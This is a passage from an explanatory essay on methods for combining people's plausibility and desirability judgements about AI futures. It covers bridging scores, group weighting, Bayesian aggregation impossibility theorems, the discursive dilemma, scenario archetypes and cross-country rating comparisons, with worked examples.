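Suppose 80, 70 and 75 per cent of three groups agree that independent inspectors should be able to switch off a dangerous AI system. Ignoring the small correction for missing votes, the Polis score is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42 and the Remesh score is 0.7. If 10, 40 and 95 per cent agree that nobody should build general AI, the scores are 0.038 and 0.1, despite one group's strong support.

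Bridging would not find a winner among A, B and C. If each group approves of its top two futures, two groups approve of each future and the third does not, so every future scores zero. But the groups might agree on particular measures, such as the inspectors, and a policymaker can often act on these without first choosing a whole future.

The two formulas also differ in what they reward. Remesh's rewards equal rates of support in the two groups, while the Polis formula rewards having as many pairs as possible with one supporter from each group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people approve. Remesh's score is highest when 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one approve, which is 60 per cent of each. The Polis score is highest when 30 people in each group approve, which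 is 43 per cent of the larger group and all of the smaller one.

Scores can also depend heavily on how the software draws the groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to votes by 2,836 people in a study of the 2007 French presidential election, in which voters could approve of several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47 per cent approval, but the method ranked him eleventh out of twelve. The team suggests an alternative that doesn't need fixed groups. For every other statement, it splits the voters into supporters and opponents, measures how well the statement being scored does on both sides, and averages the results. This method ranked Bayrou first.

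The alternative also copes better with missing votes. When the researchers hid some of the French votes to imitate how Polis chooses which statements to show people, the Polis ranking became unreliable, and at low response rates it was partly reversed. This matters because a typical Polis dataset in their collection contains only about 15 per cent of the possible votes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) goes further by offering guarantees for every possible subset of voters, not only for groups defined in advance.

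*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no significant link between vague wording and support across groups in four Polis datasets. This is some evidence against the common objection that only vague statements win support from everyone. But a precise statement can still avoid the real dispute. For example, almost everyone could agree that AI companies should publish a telephone number for complaints.

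Trade-offs may bring disagreement back into the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that interview people and then argue for them in a group. The team first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about rules for swarms of AI agents, and every one ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Disagreement lasted longer when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, since more money for one meant less for another. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but organisers could also ask human participants what they would give up.

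Even a budget can hide division. Suppose four people each want to spend everything on a different priority, and the group gives each priority 25 per cent. Anthis and colleagues measure how close a budget is to a person's wishes by adding up the differences between the two, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. By this measure, the group's budget scores only 25 out of 100 for each person.

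It is still uncertain how well bridging works compared with other methods. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reports no known earlier study that systematically compared them on criteria such as proportional representation and diversity. Gelauff cites a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, in which a summary based on voting theory left people feeling better represented than a Polis summary did. There is also some doubt about whether Polis measures opinion or changes it, because participants may see the results while they are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether the tool is for surveying a population or developing a consensus.

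### Should large groups count for more?

Any rule that combines the ratings of different groups gives each group a weight. Suppose 70 per cent of people belong to a group that rates a future +2 on average, and 30 per cent belong to a group that rates it −3. Weighting the groups by size gives the future a mildly good score of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, while weighting them equally gives it a mildly bad score of (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5.

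Weighting each group by its size treates every person equally, but it requires a representative sample and lets a large group outvote a small one on something the small group may find unbearable. Weighting all groups equally protects small groups, which may be sensible when a future would be hard to reverse, but it makes each member of a small group count for more than each member of a large one.

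Discussion doesn't remove the need to choose weights, because some participants have more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents moved the result closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. The team then tested the process with 746 human participants, most of whom preferred to speak for themselves but rated being represented by an agent as fairer than giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. When participants spoke for themselves, the other four members of the discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people with opposing worldviews would accept the result.

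Weighting the groups equally also gives power to whoever defines them. One person in the smallest of Stone's six British mindsets would count for about as much as two in the largest. Splitting one of the Californian groups in two, as Stone did, would also have given its members two votes between them instead of one.

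## Can plausibility and desirability be merged into one score?

The common shortcut is to multiply plausibility by desirability. Many organisations score dangers as impact times probability, and Sie Dhian Ho, Elchardus and colleagues (2025), in *Between Hope and Fear*, applied the formula to public opinion for the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch centre for research on international relations. In December 2024 they asked 4,174 people in the Netherlands to rate the impact of 51 threats on the country's security and prosperity from 0 to 10. A second sample of 4,085 rated 47 hopeful developments. Respondents also said whether each development was likely within five years, where "likely" meant a probability above 75 per cent.

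Cyber sabotage of essential infrastructure scored 7.87 for impact, and 72.4 per cent of respondents called it likely. The product, 7.87 × 0.724, is 5.7.

| Threat | Impact (rank) | Share calling it likely | Product (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage of infrastructure | 7.87 (1st) | 72.4% | 5.70 (5th) |
| Involvement in a nuclear war | 7.43 (4th) | 18.0% | 1.34 (51st) |
| Corporate espionage by other countries | 6.90 (19th) | 90.2% | 6.23 (1st) |
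| Disruption by new technologies such as AI | 6.03 (47th) | 58.4% | 3.52 (41st) |

Multiplying impact by likelihood moves nuclear war from near the top of the list of threats to the bottom and puts corporate espionage first. The list of hopes changes just as much. Strengthening the economy through innovation, digitalisation and AI rises from 31st on impact to fourth on the product, because 78 per cent of people thought it likely.

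### What the product hides

The 72.4 per cent is a share of people, not a probability, so a small difference in opinion could have moved nuclear war from one end of the list to the other. If every respondent had put its chance at 70 per cent, nobody would have called it likely and its product would be zero. If they had all put it at 76 per cent, its product would be 7.43, the highest in the table.

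Real probabilities would remove that problem, but the product would still give very different dangers the same score. Suppose an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the power grid for a month has an impact of 8 and a probability of 0.2, and a flood of fake product reviews has an impact of 2 and a probability of 0.8. Both score 1.6, but the attack calls for emergency plans and spare equipment, while the reviews call for ordinary consumer protection. Sie Dhian Ho and colleagues print impact and likelihood beside the product, so readers can tell such cases apart, which they could not do from the final ranking alone.

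Multiplying plausibility by desirability is harder to defend when plausibility is a rating, because ratings aren't probabilities and an 8 may not express twice as much belief as a 4. Plausibility ratings may also rise with extra detail, so the product can favor longer scenarios. If wishful thinking raises the plausibility ratings of futures people like, the product also counts desirability twice.

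Another problem is that the ranking depends on where the desirability scale has its zero. In the earlier example, the five raters gave *Quiet Handover* averages of 8 for plausibility and 4 for desirability, and *Common Dividend* averages of 3 and 6. The products are 32 and 18, so *Quiet Handover* ranks higher. If the desirability scale ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, the same opinions would give desirability averages of −1 and +1. The products would then be −8 and +3, and *Common Dividend* would rank higher.

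Multiplying group averages can also produce a score that no reader would give. Half the readers might give a future 9 for plausibility and 1 for desirability, while the other half give it 1 and 9. Both averages are then 5 and their product is 25, even though every reader's own product is 9.

Keeping both scores is fairly easy. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots 24 AI risks by how severe experts expect them to be and how likely they are to cause significant harm. Lines on the chart show how far interventions could move each risk. Readers can see whether a measure makes a harm less likely or less severe, which a single score would not show.

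Multiplication is appropriate for calculating a policy's expected value. Decision theorists multiply the value of the policy's result in each future by the probability of that future, then add the products. This requires real probabilities, a list of futures that covers everything that could happen, and a meaningful zero point, such as having no policy. The calculation scores policies rather than futures, which makes sense because governments can choose only policies. But even when these conditions hold, a deeper problem arises if people disagree about both the probabilities and the values.

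### A rule that everyone wants and the average rejects

Imagine that a government proposes a licence for anyone who builds advanced AI. Everyone agrees that one of two futures will come about, and everyone agrees what the licence would do in each:

- In *Few Giants*, only a handful of huge companies can afford to build advanced AI. The licence makes them pass safety tests, but its cost keeps new competitors out.
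- In *Many Makers*, anyone can build advanced AI on a home computer. The licence gives small firms a badge that customers trust, but inspectors may search people's homes and computers to enforce it.

Privacy defenders are mildly pleased by the safety tests and appalled by the searches, so they value the licence at +1 in *Few Giants* and −3 in *Many Makers*. Small traders are mildly pleased by the badge and appalled at being shut out of the market, so they value it at −3 in *Few Giants* and +1 in *Many Makers*. Both groups value having no licence at 0. Privacy defenders think the technology will stay expensive and give *Few Giants* a probability of 90 per cent, while small traders expect it to become cheap and give *Many Makers* 90 per cent.

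| | Probability of *Few Giants* | Value of licence there | Probability of *Many Makers* | Value of licence there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy defenders | 90% | +1 | 10% | −3 | +0.6 |
| Small traders | 10% | −3 | 90% | +1 | +0.6 |
| Average of the groups | 50% | −1 | 50% | −1 | −1 |

For privacy defenders, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6, and it is the same for small traders, so both groups want the licence. But an analyst who averages the two groups' probabilities and values before calculating the expected value gets −1 and advises against it.

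The analyst would get −1 with any probabilities, not just 50 per cent, because the average value is −1 in both futures. If p is the probability of *Few Giants*, the licence is worth 4p − 3 to privacy defenders, who want it only if p is above 75 per cent. It is worth 1 − 4p to small traders, who want it only if p is below 25 per cent. No shared forecast would make both groups want the licence, so they agree on it only because their forecasts differ. Whichever future arrives, one group will have voted for a licence that is worth −3 to it.

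### Why a cleverer formula doesn't help

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that the problem isn't limited to averaging. They considered procedures that form the group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and the group's values only from its members' values, then choose the option with the highest expected value. An analyst follows such a procedure when they build a group map from everyone's plausibility and desirability ratings and use it to choose policy. Hylland and Zeckhauser also required that the group hold any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an option if there is another that every member prefers. They proved that a procedure can meet all these conditions only by taking the group's beliefs from a single member, whom theorists call a dictator.

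Mongin (1993), in the working paper *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (published in a journal in 1995), reaches a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He assumes only two things. Every member, and also the observer who speaks for the group, has one set of probabilities and one set of values and ranks options by expected value. The observer also respects unanimous preferences, a requirement known as the Pareto principle.

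The result depends on how strictly the observer applies that principle. The weak form requires the observer to prefer A to B whenever every member does. If the members' probabilities and values differ enough, the observer must then copy one member's probabilities and values. The strong form also requires the observer to prefer A to B whenever at least one member does and no member prefers B. No observer can then meet the conditions unless all the members have the same probabilities or the same values.

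A two-person example shows the idea of the proof. Mira and Tom compare public AI services, private AI services and no AI services, any of which a policy could bring about in either future. Mira values public services at 1, Tom values private services at 1, and each values the other two options at 0. Mira thinks *Few Giants* is 90 per cent likely, and Tom thinks it is 10 per cent likely.

The Pareto principle forces the observer's score for any policy to be a weighted sum of Mira's and Tom's expected values. Roughly, this is because the observer's score can't change unless Mira's or Tom's does, and expected values combine by simple addition. If Mira's weight is a and Tom's is b, these are the amounts that each kind of service adds to the observer's score:

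| Future | Public services | Private services |
|---|---|---|
| *Few Giants* | 0.9a | 0.1b |
| *Many Makers* | 0.1a | 0.9b |

But the observer is supposed to have a single set of values. If public services are worth twice as much as private ones, that must be true in both futures, so the ratio between the columns must be the same in each row. In the table, the ratio is 9a/b in the first row and a/9b in the second, which is 81 times smaller. The two ratios can match only if one of the weights is zero, and then the observer is copying Mira or Tom.

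Averaging can work despite the theorem if some members' beliefs or values are mixtures of other members'. A scenario set with four futures and six worldview groups always meets this condition for beliefs, because six sets of probabilities for four futures can't all be linearly independent. Even then, if members' values differ enough, the observer has to copy one member's probabilities, as Mongin explains in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

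That paper also covers the case where the value of an outcome can depend on the future in which it occurs, as the value of the licence does. The paradox then vanishes, because the observer can add up everyone's expected values. The licence gets +1.2, with 0.6 coming from each future. But nobody can work out the group's beliefs from these sums. A contribution of 0.6 from each future could mean that the group thinks both futures equally likely and values the licence at 1.2 in each. It could also mean that the group gives *Few Giants* a probability of 75 per cent and values the licence at 0.8 there and 2.4 in *Many Makers*. The group therefore has no judgement map. Mongin also tests an intermediate approach that does determine each person's probabilities, and finds similar impossibility results, though under stronger assumptions.

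### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin's own response is to question the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he describes a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation is ready to pay for it.

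Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity", agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons for it. He argues that an observer needs reasons to favour the bridge, and that the citizens' preferring it isn't itself a reason. The only reasons available are the citizens' own, and these conflict, so the observer has no grounds for either endorsing or opposing their unanimous preference. This can happen even when everyone is rational and well informed.

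One objection is that politics depends on people supporting the same law for different reasons. Mongin partly answers this by separating preferences from decisions. If the citizens vote unanimously for the bridge, democratic principles may make the decision legitimate. He denies, however, that their shared preference shows the bridge is good for the country. A government could therefore approve the licence because both groups voted for it, but its analysts shouldn't report that the licence serves everyone's interests.

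Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but both groups think the bridge is worthwhile on balance. Mongin would again deny that their agreement settles whether to build it. This is less convincing than his case against agreement that rests on rival forecasts, because both groups will get what they expected and still be glad of the bridge, whereas the licence is sure to disappoint somebody.

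### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep part of the Pareto principle. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and being killed at −5, so he will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win, so both prefer the duel, but at least one of them must be badly wrong.

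Gilboa and colleagues say only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, not that society should forbid it. They limit the Pareto principle to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If all members are indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this limited principle holds exactly when society's probabilities and values are each a weighted combination of its members' own.

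This makes it defensible to average the two axes of a judgement map separately, and it supports the analyst's −1 in the licence example. The two sets of weights can differ, so organisers could give experienced forecasters more influence over the probabilities while counting everyone's values equally. But the theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair, and it even allows one person to have all the weight unless the organisers add further conditions. The method still needs probabilities and comparable values, so it doesn't justify averaging ordinary ratings.

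Averaging people's beliefs can also give the wrong answer, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Suppose an urn contains 95 black balls and 5 white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 5 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 5 per cent, the average is 5 per cent, but the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

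Mongin points out that the difficulty disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. In a scenario project, privacy defenders may know about the cost of chips and small traders may know about cheap software, so the two groups should exchange evidence before anyone averages their forecasts.

Averaging probabilities also gives different results depending on whether people update on new evidence before or after the averaging. Suppose a new report is three times as likely in *Few Giants* as in *Many Makers*. Privacy defenders should raise their probability for *Few Giants* from 90 to about 96 per cent, and small traders should raise theirs from 10 to 25 per cent, which gives a new average of about 61 per cent. But updating the old average of 50 per cent on the same report gives 75 per cent. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this conflict by combining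 values with an ordinary weighted average and beliefs with a geometric one, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights, this gives 75 per cent in either order. The licence would still score −1, because that is its average value in both futures.

### Asking about policies directly, or keeping the maps apart

Organisers could also skip the group map and add up how good each person expects each policy to be. Economists call this the *ex ante* approach, and organisers who used it would approve the licence. In the *ex post* approach, an observer considers how people would fare in each future once it has arrived, then weighs the futures by the observer's own probabilities. An observer who adds up the groups' values would reject the licence, because the total is −2 in both futures. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the two approaches can be compatible when everyone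 accepts the same probabilities, as with a fair lottery, but not when probabilities are a matter of opinion.

The *ex ante* approach respects what people want now, and it doesn't require researchers to separate beliefs from values. But new evidence can overturn its verdicts. The report that raises small traders' probability for *Few Giants* to 25 per cent reduces the licence's expected value for them to zero. Any stronger evidence in the same direction would turn them against it.

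The *ex post* approach needs probabilities for the observer, and Mongin complains that its defenders rarely say where these come from. He also endorses a more basic criticism, that an outcome is never really final. *Many Makers* would lead to further events that nobody can foresee, so a reader who rates its desirability is partly predicting what will follow. A low rating for *Common Dividend* might mean that she dislikes equal payments, or that she likes them but expects the world tax authority to become corrupt. The vertical axis of a judgement map therefore reflects some beliefs as well as values, and researchers who want to separate them have to ask people why they gave their ratings.

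Asking for ranges can reveal whether any common ground exists. If privacy defenders give *Few Giants* a probability of 40 to 90 per cent and small traders give it 10 to 60 per cent, both groups accept anything from 40 to 60 per cent. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues that, when people have such ranges, a society respecting unanimity can take everyone's tastes into account only if at least one set of probabilities is acceptable to all of them. But overlap isn't always enough. Under a variant of the Pareto principle, the 2025 paper proves a severe impossibility even for people who accept exactly the same range of probabilities.

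A third option is to leave the two groups' maps unmerged and calculate the policy's expected value for each group. For the licence, this shows that both groups want it but expect different futures, and that each dreads a particular effect. A legislator could use this to write a better law, with no home searches and a low fee for newcomers. But separate maps don't produce a decision when the groups want different policies.

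### When majorities contradict themselves

Yes-or-no judgements cause a similar problem. Suppose three people discuss whether the government should pay staff to keep practising work that AI now does, in case *Quiet Handover* comes about. They agree it should do so only if this future is plausible and would be bad.

| | Is *Quiet Handover* plausible? | Would it be bad? | Should the government pay? |
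|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Farid | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most people think *Quiet Handover* is plausible, most think it is bad, and most reject the measure that follows from those two judgements, even though each person's answers are consistent. A minister who saw a map of the majority's views would find *Quiet Handover* among the plausible and undesirable futures. She would probably conclude that the public wanted protection, although a majority would reject the measure in a direct vote.

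This is the "discursive dilemma". List and Pettit (2001) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure, including majority voting, can always turn people's judgements on connected questions into a consistent set of group judgements while meeting a few minimal conditions similar to those in Arrow's theorem.

List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the dilemma disappears if people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. Ana, Carla and Farid can't be lined up this way. The first two questions put Ana in the middle, because she shares one yes with Carla and the other with Farid, but she is the only one who says yes to the third question, so she would have to be at one end.

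Organisers therefore have to decide whether to count votes on the reasons or on the conclusion. Voting on the reasons gives the government a coherent justification, which matters if officials must defend the policy later. But it can commit the government to a measure that most people oppose, and can even override a unanimous vote. Suppose three people think the government should set up an emergency AI office if it faces cyberattacks, mass unemployment or secret surveillance. Each person believes that a different one of these dangers is real, so all three want the office. Yet each danger loses by two votes to one, so a government that relied on those votes would conclude that no office was needed.

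Mongin (2008) blames such impossibility results on the requirement that the group follow every unanimous judgement, and compares them to spurious unanimity. For the emergency office, however, unanimity seems the better guide, because three people have each noticed a different danger and the office would be useful if any one of them were right.

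## How can maps from different groups and scenario sets be compared?

A judgement map shows what one group thinks of one scenario set. Suppose nurses in Lisbon and farmers in Kenya each write four stories about AI in 2040 and rate their own. The nurses give their favourite 9 out of 10 for desirability, and the farmers give theirs 6. The farmers may be gloomier about AI, or they may have described a less attractive future, and we can't tell which from the two maps.

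Having both groups rate the same stories avoids that problem but creates others. A set written in Lisbon may leave out the future that Kenyan farmers care about most. The groups may also read the same sentence differently. "An AI system decides who gets help" may sound like progress to people whose officials take bribes, and like a threat to people whose welfare office treats them fairly.

### Sorting many stories into a few types

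Archetype analysis is the main way to compare scenarios that different groups have written. Sitas, Harmáčková and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes*, explain that it works because many scenarios share similar storylines, assumptions and trends. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect scenarios, using fixed rules about what to include.
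2. Coders read each scenario and record its features on a standard form. For AI, these might include who controls the systems, what happens to jobs and what people value.
3. The researchers assign each scenario to a type. They can take the types from earlier work or let a computer search for common combinations of features, as in the 2025 study of co-designers.
4. They count how many scenarios of each type each group wrote, or which features go with which type.

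If the nurses and the farmers each wrote a story in which the state runs AI as a public service, the researchers could compare how the two groups rated that type of story.

The largest example is about nature rather than AI. *The role of values in future scenarios* (2023) draws on a review of more than 460 scenarios, visions and similar works from universities, companies, governments, non-governmental organisations and the arts. Harmáčková and other researchers carried out the review for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. As in the 2025 study, they recorded what the people in each story value about nature and their reasons, such as a personal tie to a river their family has long cared for. The researchers then sorted the stories into seven archetypes from an earlier IPBES assessment.

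| Archetypes | The world they describe | What people in them value |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Competition, Inequality, Breakdown | Growing gaps in wealth and power, weak social bonds, loose regulation | Mostly their own wealth and security, and material goods |
| Business as Usual, Economic Optimism | Continued growth, with technology expected to solve environmental problems | Much the same, with some concern for things like clean water and scenery |
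| Global Sustainable Development, Regional Sustainability | International cooperation, or simpler lives and more local government | Material goods too, but also fairness, care, culture and nature for its own sake |

Harmáčková's team concludes that societies hoping for futures like those in the last row need to base decisions on shared well-being, possibly more than on individual well-being. The review can't establish this because the futures are imaginary, and writers who believe that greed ruins societies will portray ruined societies as greedy. The team also suggests that characters in the bleak stories may become selfish because their world is harsh, which would make their values a result of the bad future rather than its cause.

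The words "dystopian" and "sustainable" came from the scenario writers, so the table doesn't show which futures the public would want. The collection had few bleak futures, which makes the first row less certain than the others.

Harrison, Harmáčková and colleagues (2019) had already used six of the archetypes, all except Breakdown, to compare scenarios for Europe and Central Asia. In *Synthesizing plausible futures for biodiversity and ecosystem services*, they examined what each archetype assumed and how it would affect nature and the benefits people get from it. They found trade-offs between these benefits. For example, people might drain a marsh to grow more food and lose its protection against floods. How a society resolved these trade-offs depended on its political and social values.

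Scenarios in which governments act early and consider the environment in every sector generally softened the trade-offs more than scenarios with isolated environmental policies. Archetypes with more diverse values also met more policy goals, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This is partly to be expected, because those goals cover many aims and a society that pursues only one will miss most of the others.

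### What the coding loses

Sorting stories into types removes details that people may have been judging. Several AI scenario sets include a future with slow progress, and a coder might put the gentle ending of *Plateau* in the same type as the European Commission's story of a collapsing AI boom. If one group rated the first story 8 and another rated the second 2, an analyst who compared only the types would wrongly conclude that the groups disagree about slow progress.

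Coders also have to interpret the scenarios. The 2023 review found that scenarios rarely state the values behind people's actions and that most lump different social groups together. If a story says that everyone rents their household robot, one coder may record thrift and another the loss of independence.

Researchers can check for this by having two people code the same scenarios separately. The share of identical answers is a misleading measure, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for that:

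κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether people keep control of AI in each of 100 scenarios. They both say yes for 70 and no for 10. They disagree about the other 20, and each says yes to 10 of those. They therefore agree on 80 per cent of the scenarios. But because each coder says yes to 80 per cent, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Many researchers want at least 0.6, though any cut-off is only a convention. These coders would need clearer definitions before anyone used their results.

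Other teams settle coding differences by discussion. *Making sense of youth futures narratives* (2022) describes a study in Italy of 223 essays in which students aged 17 to 19 imagined an ideal day in 2040. Four researchers first coded a sample of essays separately and then compared their answers. Their original list of themes didn't separate one-sided essays from more complex ones, so they replaced it with five contrasts, such as natural versus artificial. Discussion can improve the categories, but it doesn't show whether a new team would code the essays the same way.

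### Comparing wishes with existing scenarios

Researchers in the Netherlands compared what 83 stakeholders in ten groups said they wanted from farmland with what existing scenarios would provide, without asking people to rate the scenarios. They took the wishes of stakeholders such as supermarkets, pension funds and farmers' organisations from published statements, and those of citizens from EU opinion polls. They then merged nine scenarios from six earlier studies into four, and scored each for nine public goods, such as biodiversity, clean water and recreation.

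A scenario scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for each good (e), and so did the wishes of citizens, while other stakeholders' wishes had only two levels (d). A good that was central to a stakeholder's statement had a weight (w) of 2, one that it merely mentioned had a weight of 1, and the rest had none. The formula amounts to this:

agreement = 100 × (1 − Σ w|e − d| / Σ w)

A farmers' union might make biodiversity a central aim (weight 2) and mention the climate in passing (weight 1). If a scenario scores 0.5 for biodiversity and 1 for the climate, the weighted difference is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1, out of a total weight of 3. Agreement is therefore about 67 per cent.

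A scenario that combined intensive and less intensive farming by region scored highest, with 83 per cent. The scenario for nature-friendly farming across the whole country scored 78 per cent, the one for protecting meadow birds 58 per cent and the one for raising productivity 34 per cent. The researchers also interviewed women from the largest farmers' organisation and a group of ecological farmers, because Dutch policy debates often overlook them. Both groups recognised the scenarios and found them plausible.

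The formula favours generous scenarios. Stakeholders other than citizens either want a good or give it no weight, so none of them can want less of anything. A scenario that provided every good in full would score 100 with all of these stakeholders, whatever it cost. The regional scenario might force some farms to close or move, but the score leaves this out. The researchers also caution that companies' published green statements may not match their behaviour.

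The same design could compare published AI policies from trade unions, companies and ministries with the five UK scenarios. It would need negative scores, because some organisations want AI to make welfare decisions and others want to prevent it.

### Twelve scenarios in four countries

The most direct design has everyone rate the same set of scenarios. Science Park Borås' *Four Nations, Twelve Tomorrows* describes a survey by a Swedish innovation centre and the consultancy Kairos Future. In February 2025, 2,358 people in France, Germany, Poland and Spain rated twelve short scenarios about sustainable living in 2035 for desirability and likelihood. A panel company chose respondents to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Respondents didn't see the scenarios' titles, so the titles couldn't reveal the organisers' opinion.

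The analysts scored each scenario by subtracting the share of people who found it undesirable from the share who found it desirable, and did the same for likelihood. A desirability score of +1 would mean that everyone found the scenario desirable. Like an average, this score can hide disagreement.

In the scenario about AI, a phone assistant orders the right amount of groceries, picks long-lasting gadgets and chooses the most sustainable options for its user. In Germany, 22 per cent found this desirable and 64 per cent found it repulsive, a score of about −0.42. In Spain, 44 per cent found it desirable. Across the four countries, it was the only scenario that people thought likely but undesirable. Many said that it would threaten their privacy or that people should make the final decision.

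These countries didn't choose the scenarios, and the published versions contain Swedish details. They say that more "Swedes" will work in manufacturing and that some laws will bypass the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. If the translators kept these details, Polish respondents were judging Sweden's future. Some of the report's figures are also impossible. For instance, it says that 68 per cent of Spaniards found rule by experts desirable and 37 per cent strongly rejected it, which adds up to 105 per cent.

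The survey asked whether people could help to bring about the scenarios they liked. Spaniards were the most likely to say yes for all twelve, and Germans the least likely. Spaniards may be more confident, but people in some countries are also readier to agree with survey questions, and Science Park Borås warns that countries may use scales differently. Germans gave the highest approval to a scenario about strict recycling rules, so their dislike of the AI assistant probably isn't just a habit of giving low marks.

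### Stories that citizens label themselves

*Emergent patterns*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the method used in the EU's #OurFutures project. Participants write a very short story, in any of the EU's 24 official languages, about the Europe they would like in 2040. They then answer questions about it, such as how they feel about the story and who would have to act. The analysts rely on these answers, so they don't have to guess whether a story about robot nurses is hopeful or sad.

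The Joint Research Centre's *The future of Europe* (2023) covers the first 591 stories, which people submitted between June 2021 and May 2022. More than 40 per cent were about climate and nature, 8 per cent about work and 6 per cent about migration. Seventy per cent of the writers had only positive feelings about their story, but half were highly concerned about the future. The stories usually presented technology as helpful, especially in medicine, and only a few writers feared that it would take control of society. The stories predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of views on AI today.

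The first writers also did not represent Europe well. Most came from Greece and Slovenia, and about half were students. Unemployed, retired and financially insecure people were underrepresented, which may be why so few stories were about work. The European Commission's *Our Futures* invites workshop organisers to contribute the stories they collect, so the number of stories from a country also depends on who runs workshops there.

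The collection has since grown to 4,015 contributions. The Joint Research Centre's *Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) selected 700 stories that explicitly mentioned related themes and found tensions between environmental protection and economic growth, and between rapid innovation and cultural continuity. Because the stories were chosen for their subject, they can show how people discuss fairness between generations but not how many Europeans care about it.

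#OurFutures can't produce a full judgement map either. Participants write about futures they want, so nearly every story is desirable to its author. Their answers about likelihood could still reveal which hopes people consider realistic.

### Does a 7 mean the same thing everywhere?

Ratings have measurement invariance if people with the same opinion give the same rating, on average, whichever country they live in. A simple model shows what can go wrong:

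rating = a + b × opinion + random error

Here *a* is how high people in a country generally score, and *b* is how strongly they spread their answers across the scale. If *b* is the same in two countries, analysts can compare the gap between two scenarios in one country with the same gap in the other. To compare the countries' averages, they also need *a* to be the same.

Testing this normally takes several questions about the same opinion. Researchers could ask four questions about how welcome *Common Dividend* would be. If Germans and Spaniards who answer three of the questions alike consistently differ on the fourth, its wording probably means something different to each group. But if Spaniards score one point higher on all four out of habit, the test can't distinguish that habit from a real difference of opinion. Most scenario surveys ask for only one desirability rating per story, so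 researchers can't run even this test on their data.

One remedy is to have every group rate a few shared stories as well as its own. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues used a similar method in 2004. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, and Chinese respondents reported more. Everyone also rated invented characters, including a man without clean water who couldn't vote. When the team compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the characters, the order reversed.

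Suppose the nurses and farmers rate three shared stories for desirability:

| Shared story | Nurses | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a cheap cure for malaria | 9 | 7 |
| AI slightly changes which films people see advertised | 5 | 5 |
| Criminals use AI to empty pensioners' bank accounts | 1 | 3 |

The farmers' ratings equal 2.5 + 0.5 × the nurses' ratings, so the farmers seem to avoid the ends of the scale. Their rating of 6 for their favourite story corresponds to (6 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 7 on the nurses' scale, which reduces the gap between the two groups' favourites from three points to two.

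This correction works only if both groups value the shared stories equally. Malaria kills many people in Kenya and hardly anyone in Portugal, so the farmers may want the cure more than the nurses, and the correction would then be too small. Organisers therefore need short, clear-cut stories for adjusting the scale and fuller scenarios for learning where groups disagree. Each country could contribute one of the fuller scenarios, so that everyone has some say in what the others judge. No published study appears to have tried this with worldview-based scenarios about AI.

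### AI maps and the weight of countries

Countries differ in how much AI their people encounter, which affects ratings on both axes of the map. Someone whose bank and clinic already use AI may find *Quiet Handover* highly plausible because she recognises it, while someone who has never used a chatbot has to imagine it. Organisers should describe what a system does rather than use terms such as "AI agent", and ask people what AI they have used.

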